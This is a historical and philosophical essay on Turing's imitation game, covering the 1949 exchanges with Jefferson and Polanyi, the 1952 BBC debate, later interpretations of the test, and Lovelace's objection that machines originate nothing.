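# Can machines think, discover or understand? Turing's imitation game and the debate that followed

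## Computers and their critics in Britain before 1950

The question of whether a machine can think became practical in Britain in the late 1940s, when a few laboratories built some of the first electronic computers. Alan Turing (1912–1954), a mathematician who designed one of these machines and wrote programs for another, expected computers to eventually compete with people in every intellectual field. Several of his colleagues disagreed and argued with him in newspapers, in lectures and at a university seminar. In 1950 he answered them with a paper that replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game of questions and answers. People have argued about that game, and about later programs and tests, ever since.

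People on both sides have often failed to distinguish between thinking, discovering and understanding, though each calls for different evidence. Whether a machine has discovered something depends on how new its result is and how much of the work its programmer did beforehand, and an outsider can check both. Whether it understands what it writes depends on whether the symbols mean anything to it, and correct answers alone may not show that. "Thinking" has the loosest meaning of the three. Some people apply it to anything that solves problems or holds a conversation, and others reserve it for beings that feel and know that they feel.

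### A clerk with a rule book

By mid-1949 two of the British machines were running, one at Manchester University and the other, the EDSAC, at Cambridge. A third, the ACE, which Turing had designed for the National Physical Laboratory near London, was still unfinished. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) gives these dates.

A "computer" could still mean a person who did calculations for a living, and Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained the new machines by comparing them to such a person. This clerk follows a book of rules and has no authority to depart from them. His employer changes the book for each new job, and he has unlimited paper for his calculations. A digital computer has three parts that together do what the clerk does. The store holds information and corresponds to both the clerk's calculation paper and his rule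 book. The executive unit performs single operations, such as multiplying two numbers. The control makes sure that the machine carries out the right instructions in the right order.

The store holds the rules as well as the numbers, so each instruction is written as a number. In Turing's example, 6809430217, the last two digits stand for addition and the other eight give two positions in the store. The machine adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the result in 4302. The control normally follows the instructions in sequence, but one kind of instruction sends it to another position, and a second kind does so only if a certain position holds a zero. These let the machine repeat the same few instructions until some condition holds.

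Turing compared this to a mother who wants her son to call at the cobbler's every morning on his way to school. She can ask him afresh each day, or pin up one notice in the hall telling him to call for the shoes and to destroy the notice once he has brought them home. Reusing instructions in this way makes the machines worth having. Max Newman, the Manchester mathematician who had largely started the computer project there, said in a 1951 radio talk quoted by Jones that if 100,000 operations needed 100,000 separate instructions, whoever punched the tape might as usefully do the sums with a pencil.

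A program is a list of such instructions. Programming a machine for a job means putting the right list into its store, and nothing else about the machine has to change.

### One machine in place of many

Turing placed digital computers in a wider class that he called discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. He admitted that, strictly speaking, no such machines exist, because everything moves continuously. A light switch, for example, passes through positions between off and on, but for most purposes we can ignore them.

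Turing's smallest example is a wheel that clicks through a third of a turn every second. A lever can stop the wheel, and a lamp lights when it is in one of its three positions. A small table of states can describe the whole machine.

| Position now | Next position, wheel free | Next position, lever holding it | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | on |

Anyone who has this table, and knows where the wheel started and what the lever did, can say where the wheel will be at any later moment.

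The Manchester computer is the same kind of machine as the wheel but has vastly more states, about 2 to the power 165,000 by Turing's estimate. He measured storage capacity by the logarithm to base two of the number of states, which gives 1.6 for the wheel and about 165,000 binary digits, or some 20 kilobytes, for the Manchester machine. His itemised figures, for 64 magnetic tracks, eight electronic tubes and some miscellaneous items, add up to 174,380, and he does not explain the difference. For comparison, he imagined a clerk with a hundred sheets of paper, each with fifty lines of thirty digits. Three Manchester machines together would have about as many states as the paper.

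Anyone with the table for any discrete-state machine can work out what the machine will do next by finding the row for its present state and the column for the input, then reading the entry where they meet. This is a clerical job, so a digital computer can do it. With the table in its store, and with enough storage and speed, the computer can produce the same outputs as the original machine, and a person who could only exchange signals with the two would be unable to tell them apart. With a different table, it mimics a different machine. This property is called universality, and Turing had worked out the idea in 1936, before any such machine existed.

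Universality changes what "can machines do X?" means. If any discrete-state machine can do X, then an ordinary digital computer that is large and fast enough can do X, given the right program. The question becomes whether such a program exists and whether anybody can find it. Without universality, a critic could keep pointing to machines that fail at X, and an engineer could keep promising a better design. The argument does not show that there is a program for everything people do, or that a brain is close enough to a discrete-state machine for the argument to apply to it. Turing's critics of 1949 could object on either point.

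Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design for a digital computer, would have run on wheels and cards. Turing concluded that, since all digital computers are in a sense equivalent, it cannot matter much that the new ones and nerves are both electrical.

### Jefferson's sonnet

Newspapers began calling computers "electronic brains" in 1946, despite protests from the physicist Douglas Hartree. That November, Turing told *The Daily Telegraph* that in perhaps thirty years it would be as easy to ask a machine a question as to ask a man. Gonçalves's *Can machines think?* traces the controversy from those weeks to Turing's 1950 paper and presents the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson as the leading antagonist.

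Jefferson, like Newman, was a professor at Manchester. On 9 June 1949 he gave the Lister Oration, *The mind of mechanical man*, at the Royal College of Surgeons in London. He said he would not agree that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or concerto from "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by putting symbols together at random, and know that it had written it. He also said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, though an engineer could easily make one signal these feelings.

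A poem alone could not meet this demand, because Jefferson was asking what caused the poem. After Turing's paper appeared, the Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays defended Jefferson on that ground. He argued in *Can Machines Think?* that "felt" is the operative word, and that how someone reaches a result matters as much as the result. A man who picks the Derby winner by sticking a pin in the racing page has not exercised judgment. But nobody else can inspect the feeling Jefferson demanded. Turing replied in his 1950 paper that by Jefferson's standard we could not be sure that other people think either. He owned an offprint of Jefferson's oration, which is now item AMT/B/44 in the Turing Archive at King's College, Cambridge.

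García (2024), in *Thought experiments in the Jefferson-Turing controversy*, describes the arguments in Jefferson's oration besides the one about the sonnet. Jefferson observed that people can lose large parts of the brain without serious loss of memory, while the calculating machines built so far could not survive comparable damage. He also said that hormones and emotion affect human thought. Even a machine that used words would fall short, he argued, because it would also have to create concepts and find for itself the words to express what it had added to knowledge. This last requirement was a demand for discovery, and a sceptic can examine a new concept more directly than a feeling.

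García also corrects the easy misreading that Jefferson was defending an immaterial soul. Jefferson thought the variety of human behaviour probably came from the sheer number of connections in the nervous system, and he expected medicine to explain it, with mathematicians supplying analogies at most. On this reading, he and Turing agreed that the mind has a natural explanation but disagreed about which science would provide it.

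*The Times* covered the oration under the headline "No mind for mechanical man" and asked the Manchester laboratory for a reply. In his answer, published on 11 June, Turing said that people would need some experience with the machine before they knew its capabilities, and that it might take years to adjust to the new possibilities. But he saw no reason why it should not enter any field normally covered by the human intellect and eventually compete there on equal terms. He did not exclude even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

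An editorial in the *British Medical Journal* supposed, probably rightly, that Turing did not mean this too seriously. The joke does not address Jefferson's point, since it concerns who might enjoy the sonnet, not what its author felt. Jefferson retold the story in a 1960 postscript to the oration, writing that Turing had believed the machines "had all but solved at once" the problem of mind and brain. Turing's statement in *The Times* is much more cautious.

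### The Manchester seminar

On 27 October 1949 the philosophy department at Manchester brought participants in the debate together. Dorothy Emmet, the professor of philosophy, organised the meeting with Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had recently moved to a chair of social studies. Turing, Newman and Jefferson came, as did the zoologist J. Z. Young, who talked about octopus memory. A member of the department took notes, which Jack Copeland later edited as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. The note-taker reduced most speeches to a line or two and could not always name the speaker, so the notes are not a reliable record of anyone's exact words. Hodges, in *Discussion on the Mind and the Computing Machine, 27 October 1949*, counts the meeting among the things that stimulated Turing's 1950 paper.

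Polanyi had circulated a statement of his position some weeks earlier, which Blum (2010) prints in full in *Michael Polanyi*. It starts from the premise that a computing machine can do just what a formal system can do, which is to handle symbols according to exact rules. Polanyi then gave several examples of things that minds can do and rules cannot. One drew on Kurt Gödel's proof that no consistent set of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic. Polanyi held that a mathematician can always recognise truths that the axioms do not yield, and that a machine cannot.

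Polanyi took another example from the law. Reformers in France and Switzerland had tried to make judges apply the code strictly, but a body of interpretation grew up around it. Following Kant, Polanyi explained that a rule for applying rules would need a further rule for its own application, so at some point a person must simply judge. He thought science also depends on such judgment, because no formal criterion separates the empirical conclusions we accept from those we reject.

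The regress is real, but it is less clear that it counts against machines in particular. In Turing's description, the control follows instructions because its builders made it that way, not because it consults a further rule about how to follow them. A defender of Polanyi would say that this is exactly how machines differ from minds, since the control conforms to the rule without grasping it. A reader of Polanyi's statement, whose handwriting Blum thinks could be Turing's, disagreed on a related point. Where Polanyi says that our minds do not share the limits of formal languages, the reader wrote, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes."

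Newman opened the recorded discussion by answering the argument from Gödel. He said that the statements Gödel showed to be unprovable from a given set of axioms are produced by a definite rule, so a machine can produce them. He thought that logic could not settle the question of minds and machines, which rested on a belief that a machine cannot do anything radically new. That belief was something to investigate by experiment. The interesting question, he thought, was whether a machine could have produced Gödel's original paper, which seemed to require "an original set of syntheses".

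Blum reads Newman as conceding that machines do nothing new, while Gonçalves reads him as calling the question empirical. Newman's mention of experiment favours Gonçalves's reading. On either reading, Newman distinguished applying a method from inventing one. A machine that produces thousands of Gödel's unprovable statements is applying a method. To credit it with inventing one, someone would have to show that it arrived at the idea of the proof without getting it from a programmer.

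Polanyi focused on understanding and kept returning to what he called the semantic function, which he placed outside any formal system. His later book *Personal Knowledge* (1958), which Blum quotes, argues that a formal system works only for somebody who can identify its symbols, knows what they mean and acknowledges a proof as a proof. In the second session he concluded that a mind, unlike a machine, cannot be fully specified.

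Turing replied that people call the mind unspecifiable only because nobody has yet specified it. He said that an observer could not work out the program of even a fairly simple machine, and that "we are in the same position" with the brain, so it does not follow that the mind is unspecifiable.

Turing's reply is sound as far as it goes. The simple machine has a complete specification, because a programmer wrote one, but an observer studying the machine from outside could fail to recover the specification. So failure to specify a thing is poor evidence that it has no specification. This gives no reason to think that the mind has one, and Turing did not claim otherwise. Somebody then asked him to clarify his point about the undiscoverable program, but the notes contain no answer.

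Polanyi answered that any specification of a mind's operations leaves some elements unspecified, and that accepting someone as a person means accepting this. He had not based his claim on science's failure so far to specify them. Mays, who was present, commented years later that Turing was treating mind and brain as the same thing, whereas Polanyi would have agreed that the brain can be specified. That seems right, and it explains why neither man persuaded the other.

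The other half of Polanyi's contrast, that machines are fully specifiable, got less attention than it deserved. Turing had remarked earlier in the evening that one may "play about" with a machine and get the desired result without knowing the reason. His 1950 paper also allowed for working machines whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate. Polanyi could reply that such a machine still has a table of states, however long, but its builders would be no better able to explain its behaviour than a neurologist is to explain a patient's.

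Emmet thought consciousness was the vital difference between minds and machines. Turing replied that he could add up on a blackboard either by consciously working towards the solution or by habit, while neural mechanisms ran unconsciously in both cases. He wanted to keep the conscious method separate from the mechanism. His example distinguishes two things a person might mean by following a rule, but it does not answer Emmet's point about machines.

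A Christmas postcard found by Turing's biographer Jonathan Swinton points to another meeting that December. Gonçalves places the liveliest exchanges between Turing and Jefferson there, partly because he sees none in the October notes, but those notes record at least one. Turing said that a machine that ran into a contradiction could go back over the steps that led to it. Jefferson thought this counted against the machine, and asked whether human beings do that kind of thing. "Yes," said Turing, "mathematicians", and someone murmured a doubt about whether mathematicians are human beings.

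By February 1952 Jefferson was more willing to say that machines think. In notes on a lecture he gave that month, which Blum also prints, he allows that a machine that solves chess problems is thinking, "of a sort", and that it learns when its operators tell it to discard everything but solutions. He still denied that machines could make discoveries. He told his audience that the human mind, unlike the machine, can evolve something new. The machine's results sometimes surprise people, he said, but people always find that they might have thought of those results in advance.

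## Turing's imitation game

Turing published his answer to these critics in October 1950, in the philosophy journal *Mind*. His friend Robin Gandy, a logician, recalled in a passage quoted by Gonçalves that Turing wrote the paper quickly and read parts of it aloud with a smile, "sometimes with a giggle". Gandy called the paper propaganda. Turing wanted philosophers, mathematicians and scientists to take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently as well as calculate. The paper is funny and easy to read, but its central game changes several times, and readers still disagree about what Turing was proposing. He had tried out a simpler game two years before.

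### Chess in two rooms

Turing (1948), in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for the National Physical Laboratory, described an experiment with three men. A and C are rather poor chess players. B is a mathematician who operates a "paper machine" by following written rules to choose moves, as a computer would follow its program. C sits in one room and exchanges moves with either A or the paper machine in another. Turing thought that C might find it quite difficult to tell which he was playing. He added that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment himself, but he gave no results.

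The experiment appears under the heading "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing thought that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict what it does, or if we see little plan in it, we are not tempted to call it intelligent. So one man may think a machine intelligent while another, who has found out its rules, does not. C is in the first man's position because he sees the moves but not the rules.

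Turing made the human opponent a poor player. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, explain this choice by citing psychological studies in which weak players rely more on searching through possible moves and strong players more on recognising familiar positions. They argue that a poor player concentrating on the board therefore works rather like a machine, and conclude that the game shows people approximating machines. A plainer explanation is that a strong player would have given himself away by winning, since rules that one man could work by hand would play only what Turing called "a not very bad game". Temtsin and Bartneck also treat C's difficulty as something Turing had found, but Turing said only that C may have it.

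By 1950 conversation had replaced chess in Turing's test. In 1948 he had written that learning languages would be the most impressive thing a machine could do, since it is the most human, but he feared that it depended too much on sense organs and movement. Gonçalves argues that the 1949 debates changed his mind. Polanyi dismissed chess as an art whose rules anyone can specify, and Jefferson wanted a machine to write sonnets. The dates fit this account, and the 1950 paper quotes Jefferson at length. Turing still ended the paper by recommending that people try both chess and spoken English as starting points.

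### A man, a woman and a machine

Turing opened by refusing to define "machine" and "think". If ordinary usage fixes what these words mean, he wrote, then a Gallup poll could tell us whether machines think, which is absurd. He replaced the question with a different one, which he introduced with a party game.

Turing first describes the game with three human players. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit out of sight of an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to say which is which. A tries to mislead C, and B tries to help. They type their answers so that C can't identify them by voice. If C asks about the length of A's hair, A might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. B can insist that she is the woman, but this doesn't help because A can type the same words.

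Turing then asked whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes A's part as when the players are a man and a woman. The game with a man and a woman is the baseline. Suppose interrogators misidentify the players in 30 of 100 such games. A machine does as well as the man if interrogators also go wrong in 30 of 100 games when it plays, so it doesn't have to fool them even half the time.

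Taken literally, this means the machine must try to pass for a woman, since that was A's job. But Turing soon wrote that the machine's best strategy is probably to give the answers a man would naturally give, and at the end of his fifth section a man takes B's part. Jack Copeland, introducing Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, notes that Susan Sterrett and Saul Traiger have defended the literal reading. He rejects it because in Turing's later descriptions the machine pretends to be a man or imitates a brain. He thinks the game with a man and a woman is part of how the test is scored.

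Gonçalves thinks that Turing meant the gender game seriously, as an answer to Jefferson. In his 1949 oration, Jefferson had said that sex hormones produce peculiarities of behaviour that no automaton would show. He imagined that a real tortoise would find one of Grey Walter's mechanical ones "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". Turing's game likewise pairs an imitation with the real thing. The evidence for this reading is circumstantial. Turing never mentions the tortoise in the paper, and the two passages reported as heavily marked in his copy of the oration are the one about the sonnet and one about Descartes.

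The answers are typed, so physical abilities don't count in the game. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for failing to shine in beauty competitions. The interrogator may ask about anything but cannot demand a practical demonstration. In Turing's specimen answers, the player declines to write a sonnet on the Forth Bridge ("I never could write poetry"), finds a checkmate after fifteen seconds, and takes thirty seconds to add 34957 to 70764, giving 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing does not comment on the slip, but he later says that a machine programmed for the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal it as a machine.

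Turing admitted that the game puts machines at a disadvantage. A man who tried to pass for a computer would fail at once because he is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can be made to play well. Passing was therefore supposed to be evidence of thinking, though a machine that failed might still think in its own way.

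Turing allows only digital computers to take the machine's part. He would have liked to permit every engineering technique, but a biologist might one day rear a person from a single skin cell, and nobody would call that constructing a thinking machine. The restriction is harmless because digital computers are universal, meaning that one with enough storage and speed can imitate any discrete-state machine. Turing's final question is therefore whether one particular computer, given enough storage and speed and the right program, could play A's part satisfactorily, with a man as B. A bad performance by any existing machine would not settle this, because Turing was asking whether a suitable program could exist.

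### Two forecasts

Turing made two predictions, which people often treat as one. The first was about the game. He wrote that in about fifty years it would be possible to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. Random guessing would be right half the time, so he was predicting that interrogators would do at best moderately better than chance. Copeland has found writers who reverse the figure and say Turing predicted that machines would deceive people 70 per cent of the time.

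The storage figure is about 125 megabytes, roughly 6,000 times the capacity Turing gave for the Manchester machine and half of what he gave for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would produce roughly 1.1 billion digits, which may be how he estimated the size of the job. He wanted a quicker method, and proposed teaching a machine instead of writing everything out.

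Turing's second prediction was that by the end of the century, the use of words and general educated opinion would have changed so much that one could "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". He considered the original question, "Can machines think?", too meaningless to deserve discussion. Either prediction could come true without the other. Advertising might lead people to talk of thinking machines long before any machine played the game well, or a machine might play it well and people might still refuse to say that it thinks.

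### Nine objections

Objections and replies take up more than a third of the paper. Later critics developed several of the objections at length, but Turing's versions are short.

| Objection | What it holds | Turing's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theological | Thinking belongs to the immortal soul, which God gives only to men and women | This limits God's power; he could give a soul to a machine if he saw fit |
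| "Heads in the sand" | Thinking machines would be too dreadful, so let us hope they are impossible | This calls for consolation, not refutation |
| Mathematical | Logic proves that for any such machine there are questions it cannot answer correctly | Nobody has proved that people are free of such limits |
| Consciousness | A machine does not think unless it feels, and knows what it has done | Taken to the extreme, this means that nobody can know that anyone else thinks |
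| Various disabilities | A machine will never be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, and so on | People generalise from the few, limited machines they have seen |
| Lady Lovelace's | A machine originates nothing | Machines often surprise their programmers, and a machine might learn |
| Continuity of the nervous system | The brain does not work in discrete steps | A digital machine can give the same sort of answers, so the interrogator gains nothing |
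| Informality of behaviour | No set of rules covers everything a person should do, so people are not machines | Lacking rules of conduct is compatible with obeying laws of nature |
| Extrasensory perception | A telepathic human player would beat the machine | Put the players in a "telepathy-proof room" |

Turing meant the last entry seriously. He believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and he worried that a telepath might correctly name the suit of a hidden card 130 times in 400 while the machine, by guessing, got about 104.

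Turing suspected that many claims about machines' disabilities were the argument from consciousness in disguise. If you describe a method by which a machine could do what a critic says it cannot, the critic finds the method "really rather base" simply because it is mechanical. Turing was more patient with the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. A machine that works exactly as designed makes no errors of functioning, he said, but once we attach meaning to what it types, it can type something false. A machine that draws general conclusions from experience should be expected to draw a false one occasionally.

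### The examination on the sonnet

Turing gave his longest personal reply to the argument from consciousness, quoting Jefferson's demand that the machine feel its sonnet and know that it wrote it. In the most extreme form of this view, Turing said, you could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine and feeling yourself think. The same would hold for other people, so you would end up a solipsist, certain only of your own mind. To avoid arguing about this forever, he said, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

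Turing was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist, and offered him a form of the game with only one player. He pointed out that teachers already use it under the name of *viva voce*, an oral examination that finds out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. In his example, the examiner asks why the poem has "a summer's day" when "a spring day" might do as well. The candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, and the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner observes that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind being compared to Christmas. The candidate doubts that the examiner is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one.

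Turing took Jefferson's remark about merely signalling feelings to mean something like playing a recording of someone reading a sonnet. He did not think Jefferson would still call the signalling an easy contrivance if a machine could keep up answers like the candidate's.

Turing's reply is hardly needed against a solipsist, and it is much weaker against anyone else. Dorothy Emmet, who told Turing at the 1949 seminar that a machine is not conscious, gave no sign of doubting that he was. Turing offers a choice between doubting all other minds and accepting conversation as the test, but a critic can reject both. She may believe that other people think and feel partly because of what they say, and partly because they have brains and bodies like hers, had childhoods, and flinch when they burn a hand. A machine that talks well supplies only the first kind of evidence.

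Turing could have asked such a critic which of these likenesses matters, and why. We credit friends with thoughts without inspecting their nerves. If thinking requires a living brain, the critic should explain what the brain contributes that valves and wires cannot. That is a reasonable demand, and no one could meet it in 1950, but this does not establish that good conversation is enough to show thinking. Turing conceded that there is some mystery about consciousness, though he denied that one must solve it before discussing the game.

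The oral examination suits one half of Jefferson's demand better than the other, because questioning is our usual way to find out whether a student knows what a poem means but a poor way to find out what caused the poem. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, raises this difficulty about language models, the text-predicting neural networks behind today's chatbots. In 2023 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow asked ChatGPT why it had used female pronouns in a translation about the mathematician Vera T. Sós, and it answered that Vera is a woman's name. Rapaport asked Fortnow how he knew that this was the real explanation and not just more plausible text. Fortnow granted that there was some circularity. People invent reasons too, as Rapaport notes of some split-brain patients, so the problem is not unique to machines. But Jefferson had asked how the poem came about, and a witness can give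 an excellent reason for a line of verse that had nothing to do with how it was written.

### On the radio with Jefferson

Jefferson was able to reply in person when he debated the question with Turing, Newman and Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher who kept the discussion moving. The BBC's Third Programme broadcast the debate, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), on 14 January and again on 23 January.

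Turing again declined to define thinking. If pressed, he said, he could say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He wanted to separate the properties of a brain that matter from those that do not, such as having the consistency of cold porridge. In his revised test, a jury of people who are not experts on machines questions one hidden player at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury, and it may use tricks such as pausing or misspelling words. Turing proposed calling machines that pass "Grade A", to avoid assuming that they think.

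Turing said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine stood a chance with no questions barred. Copeland, who reprints the script alongside *Intelligent Machinery*, reads this as predicting a more substantial success than five minutes with an average interrogator, which would make it compatible with the 1950 figure. But Turing's estimates seem to have varied, since the hundred years is harder to reconcile with his 1951 radio talk. In that talk he thought it probable that by the end of the century it would be "extremely difficult" to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's.

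Jefferson did not accept that good answers were all that mattered. Thinking, he said, goes on in a creature that has to make a living, pay taxes and find food it likes, and a machine has no such environment. He wanted to see a machine refuse a program because the program offended it. Newman pointed out that he could easily write a routine that printed "I don't like your programme", and that Jefferson would rightly call it a childish trick, but that it was hard to pin down what would satisfy him. Braithwaite thought a machine might need appetites to learn from varied experience. An animal's wants direct its attention from one thing to another, and a machine fed with set problems would have nothing to direct its attention.

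Turing predicted that anyone given a full explanation of a thinking machine would say that of course a machine could do all that, but that they wouldn't call it thinking. Once people can see cause and effect at work, he said, they regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work", and one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes we do not yet understand. He had made the same point in his 1948 remark about emotional concepts. It describes what people now call the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it.

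The four men came closest to agreement over discovery. Newman asked how a machine could arrive at a concept that its programmer lacked, such as the general idea of number, which covers whole numbers, lengths and the square root of minus one. The Greeks had separate words for whole numbers and lengths, and no single idea that covered both. Turing suggested that a machine might combine words more or less at random, give the combinations marks, and begin with something easy, like grouping rain, hail, snow and sleet as "precipitation". He agreed that this would be shockingly slow. Newman, more modestly, would say that a machine had begun to think when it solved mathematical problems for which no method was known, by something like a mathematician's "sudden pounce on an idea". Near the end, Jefferson spoke of machines whose results had to "be conceded as thought", even though their wiring was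 no copy of the brain's, but he held that it was man, "that old slow coach", who had the ideas.

### What was the game for?

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computer science, wrote in 1956 that Turing had defined thinking as the ability to deceive a human questioner for a reasonable time. They objected that a machine could, in principle, do this with an enormous table that listed a suitable reply for every possible conversation up to that point. Such a machine would only look up replies, which nobody would ordinarily call thinking. The philosopher Ned Block published a version of the argument in 1981, and it often goes under his name.

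The objection succeeds if Turing was offering a definition, since a definition has to hold in imaginary cases as well as real ones. But his words suggest that he was not. He spoke of a "criterion" in 1950, said in 1952 that he did not want to give a definition, and allowed that a machine might think and still lose the game. Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, therefore takes passing to be sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He adds that Turing needed this to hold only in the actual world, where nobody can build the table. With 26 letters and a space, an interrogator could type 27^200, or about 10^286, different messages of just 200 characters, and the table would need a reply for each. Turing had told Newman in the broadcast that all the real technical difficulty lies in the time a program takes.

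This saves the principle from the table but makes it a generalisation about machines that someone could really build, so it needs evidence. The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 treating a pass as inductive evidence, a good reason to believe that a machine thinks, but one that later findings about the machine could overturn. This fits Turing's comparison with oral examinations, since an examiner who learns afterwards that the candidate had seen the questions changes the mark. If someone opened up a successful machine and somehow found a table inside, Copeland would have to give up the principle, while Moor could say that the evidence had been misleading in this case.

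Diane Proudfoot starts from Turing's 1948 remark that intelligence is an emotional concept. She takes intelligence to be response-dependent, as some philosophers take colour to be when they say that being red is looking red to normal people in normal light. Rapaport, who adopts a similar view, compares the interrogator to the judge of a cooking contest, whose verdict depends on the judge's palate as well as on the dish. This view explains why Turing wanted average interrogators and hid the machine from them. But in the 1948 passage, a man who has found out the machine's rules stops thinking it intelligent, and a defender of the view has to say why his response counts for less than that of a man who knows nothing about them. We can say what is wrong with judging a cloth's colour under a yellow lamp, but it is less obvious what is wrong with judging a machine's intelligence when we know how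 it works.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) interprets the game as a thought experiment. More than 18 of the 28 pages in Turing's paper discuss objections and learning machines, and only a little over three introduce the game. Critics such as Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford have complained that Turing keeps changing the set-up, which would be a serious fault in a real experiment but does no harm in a thought experiment. Gonçalves sees the changes as concessions to particular opponents. Turing included language because Jefferson and Polanyi demanded it, and gender to answer an argument about hormones. His choice of average interrogators also makes sense, since experts would be inclined to explain away the machine's intelligence.

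This reading explains more of the paper than the others do. It fits less well with the number and the time limit in the first forecast, or with Turing's statement that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves takes that phrase to mean building a machine that learns. The article also goes too far in claiming that Turing excluded any machine engineered specifically to pass. Turing did say in 1951 that arranging a machine's education so that it was bound to reach a planned result would be a gross form of cheating. But in 1950 he had the machine make deliberate errors to confuse the interrogator, and in 1952 he allowed it "all sorts of tricks". He hoped a machine would succeed by learning, but he never made that a rule of the game.

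### Does "a machine thinks" make sense?

Some philosophers thought the question itself was mistaken. Ludwig Wittgenstein said in 1934 that the sentence "a machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as though we had asked "Has the number 3 a colour?" Rapaport quotes this together with a 1952 passage by Wolfe Mays, who started from the *Oxford English Dictionary* and observed that by a machine we usually mean something with no private life, which does not "indulge in reverie when at its task". Jefferson had made the same complaint more bluntly in his oration, where he said that hearing people say wireless valves think was enough to make one "despair of language".

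If this is right, no experiment could show whether machines think, just as we don't discover that the number 3 is colourless by looking at it. Turing partly agreed, since he too called the question meaningless as it stood. But he expected the use of the words to change, and there is an example in his own 1950 paper, where he needed to write "human computer" when he meant a person. Rapaport points out that "computer" had come to cover two kinds of thing instead of one.

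A defender of Mays can reply that a new usage does not answer the old question. If people start to call what machines do "thinking", the sentence "machines think" may become true even though the machines have done nothing that Mays would have recognised as thought. Whether that has happened depends on how much of the old meaning the new use keeps. When "computer" came to mean a machine, it kept nearly all of the meaning that mattered, because the machine gets the same sums right. The two sides disagree about which parts of the meaning of "think" matter. For example, one side would drop the reverie that Mays mentioned, and the other would keep it.

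Rapaport, writing in January 2026, separates the two halves of Turing's forecast, the use of words and general educated opinion. In Rapaport's view, the use of words has changed. People talk to language models every day, ask them for advice and treat them as they would a human expert, and most no longer hear "machines can think" as a contradiction in terms. General educated opinion has not settled in the same way, since many specialists deny that the models are intelligent. Rapaport supports this with argument and with other writers' remarks, including Douglas Hofstadter's that one could say the models are thinking, "just in a somewhat alien way". Google and OpenAI have also both released models with "Thinking" in their names, which is a sign of changing usage but weak evidence of what anyone believes.

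None of this measures how people use the word "think". Turing thought a Gallup poll would be an absurd way to find out whether machines think, but it would be a sensible way to check his second forecast, which is about what people say and whether others contradict them. Rapaport's evidence suggests that someone who says in 2026 that a chatbot is thinking will be easily understood but should still expect to be contradicted.

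## Lovelace's objection and Samuel's checkers program

One of the nine objections Turing considered depends less than the others on what "thinking" means. According to this objection, a computer originates nothing, because its output is really the work of its programmers. Turing named it after Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician who published notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843. She wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

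Her remark might have remained known mainly to historians if Douglas Hartree had not taken it up. Hartree had written to *The Times* on 7 November 1946 to protest against the phrase "electronic brain". In a 1949 book, in a passage that Gonçalves reprints, he explained that the phrase suggests the equipment can think for itself, when in fact the designer and the operator have to do all the thinking beforehand. He found out only later that Lovelace had made the same point a century earlier. He also had a political worry, and told a newspaper in 1946 that the fashion for decrying human reason led straight to Nazism.

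Hartree thought the point left open whether somebody might one day build equipment with something like a conditioned reflex, which could serve as a basis for learning. He called this "a stimulating and exciting question". Turing agreed and added that if any discrete-state machine can think for itself, then a big and fast enough Analytical Engine could have done so too, because it was a universal machine. He said Lovelace and Babbage had no obligation to claim all that could be claimed.

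### Four claims under one name

People who cite Lovelace may mean that a machine only follows orders, that it never surprises us, that it never does anything new, or that it deserves no credit for what it does. Turing answered each of these claims, some better than others.

Turing accepted that machines only follow orders. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, which Gonçalves quotes, he said that a machine that did anything else would have made a mistake. But Lovelace wrote about what we *know how* to order. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk that the Turing Archive dates to 15 May 1951, Turing pointed out that we can give an order without knowing what will come of it. Someone can plant a seed without understanding germination, and it will still grow. A puzzle in his 1950 paper, though used there for another purpose, illustrates the same point. Anyone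 can order a computer to try every number from 50 to 200 until it finds one equal to the square of the sum of its digits, but most people who gave the order would not know that the answer is 81.

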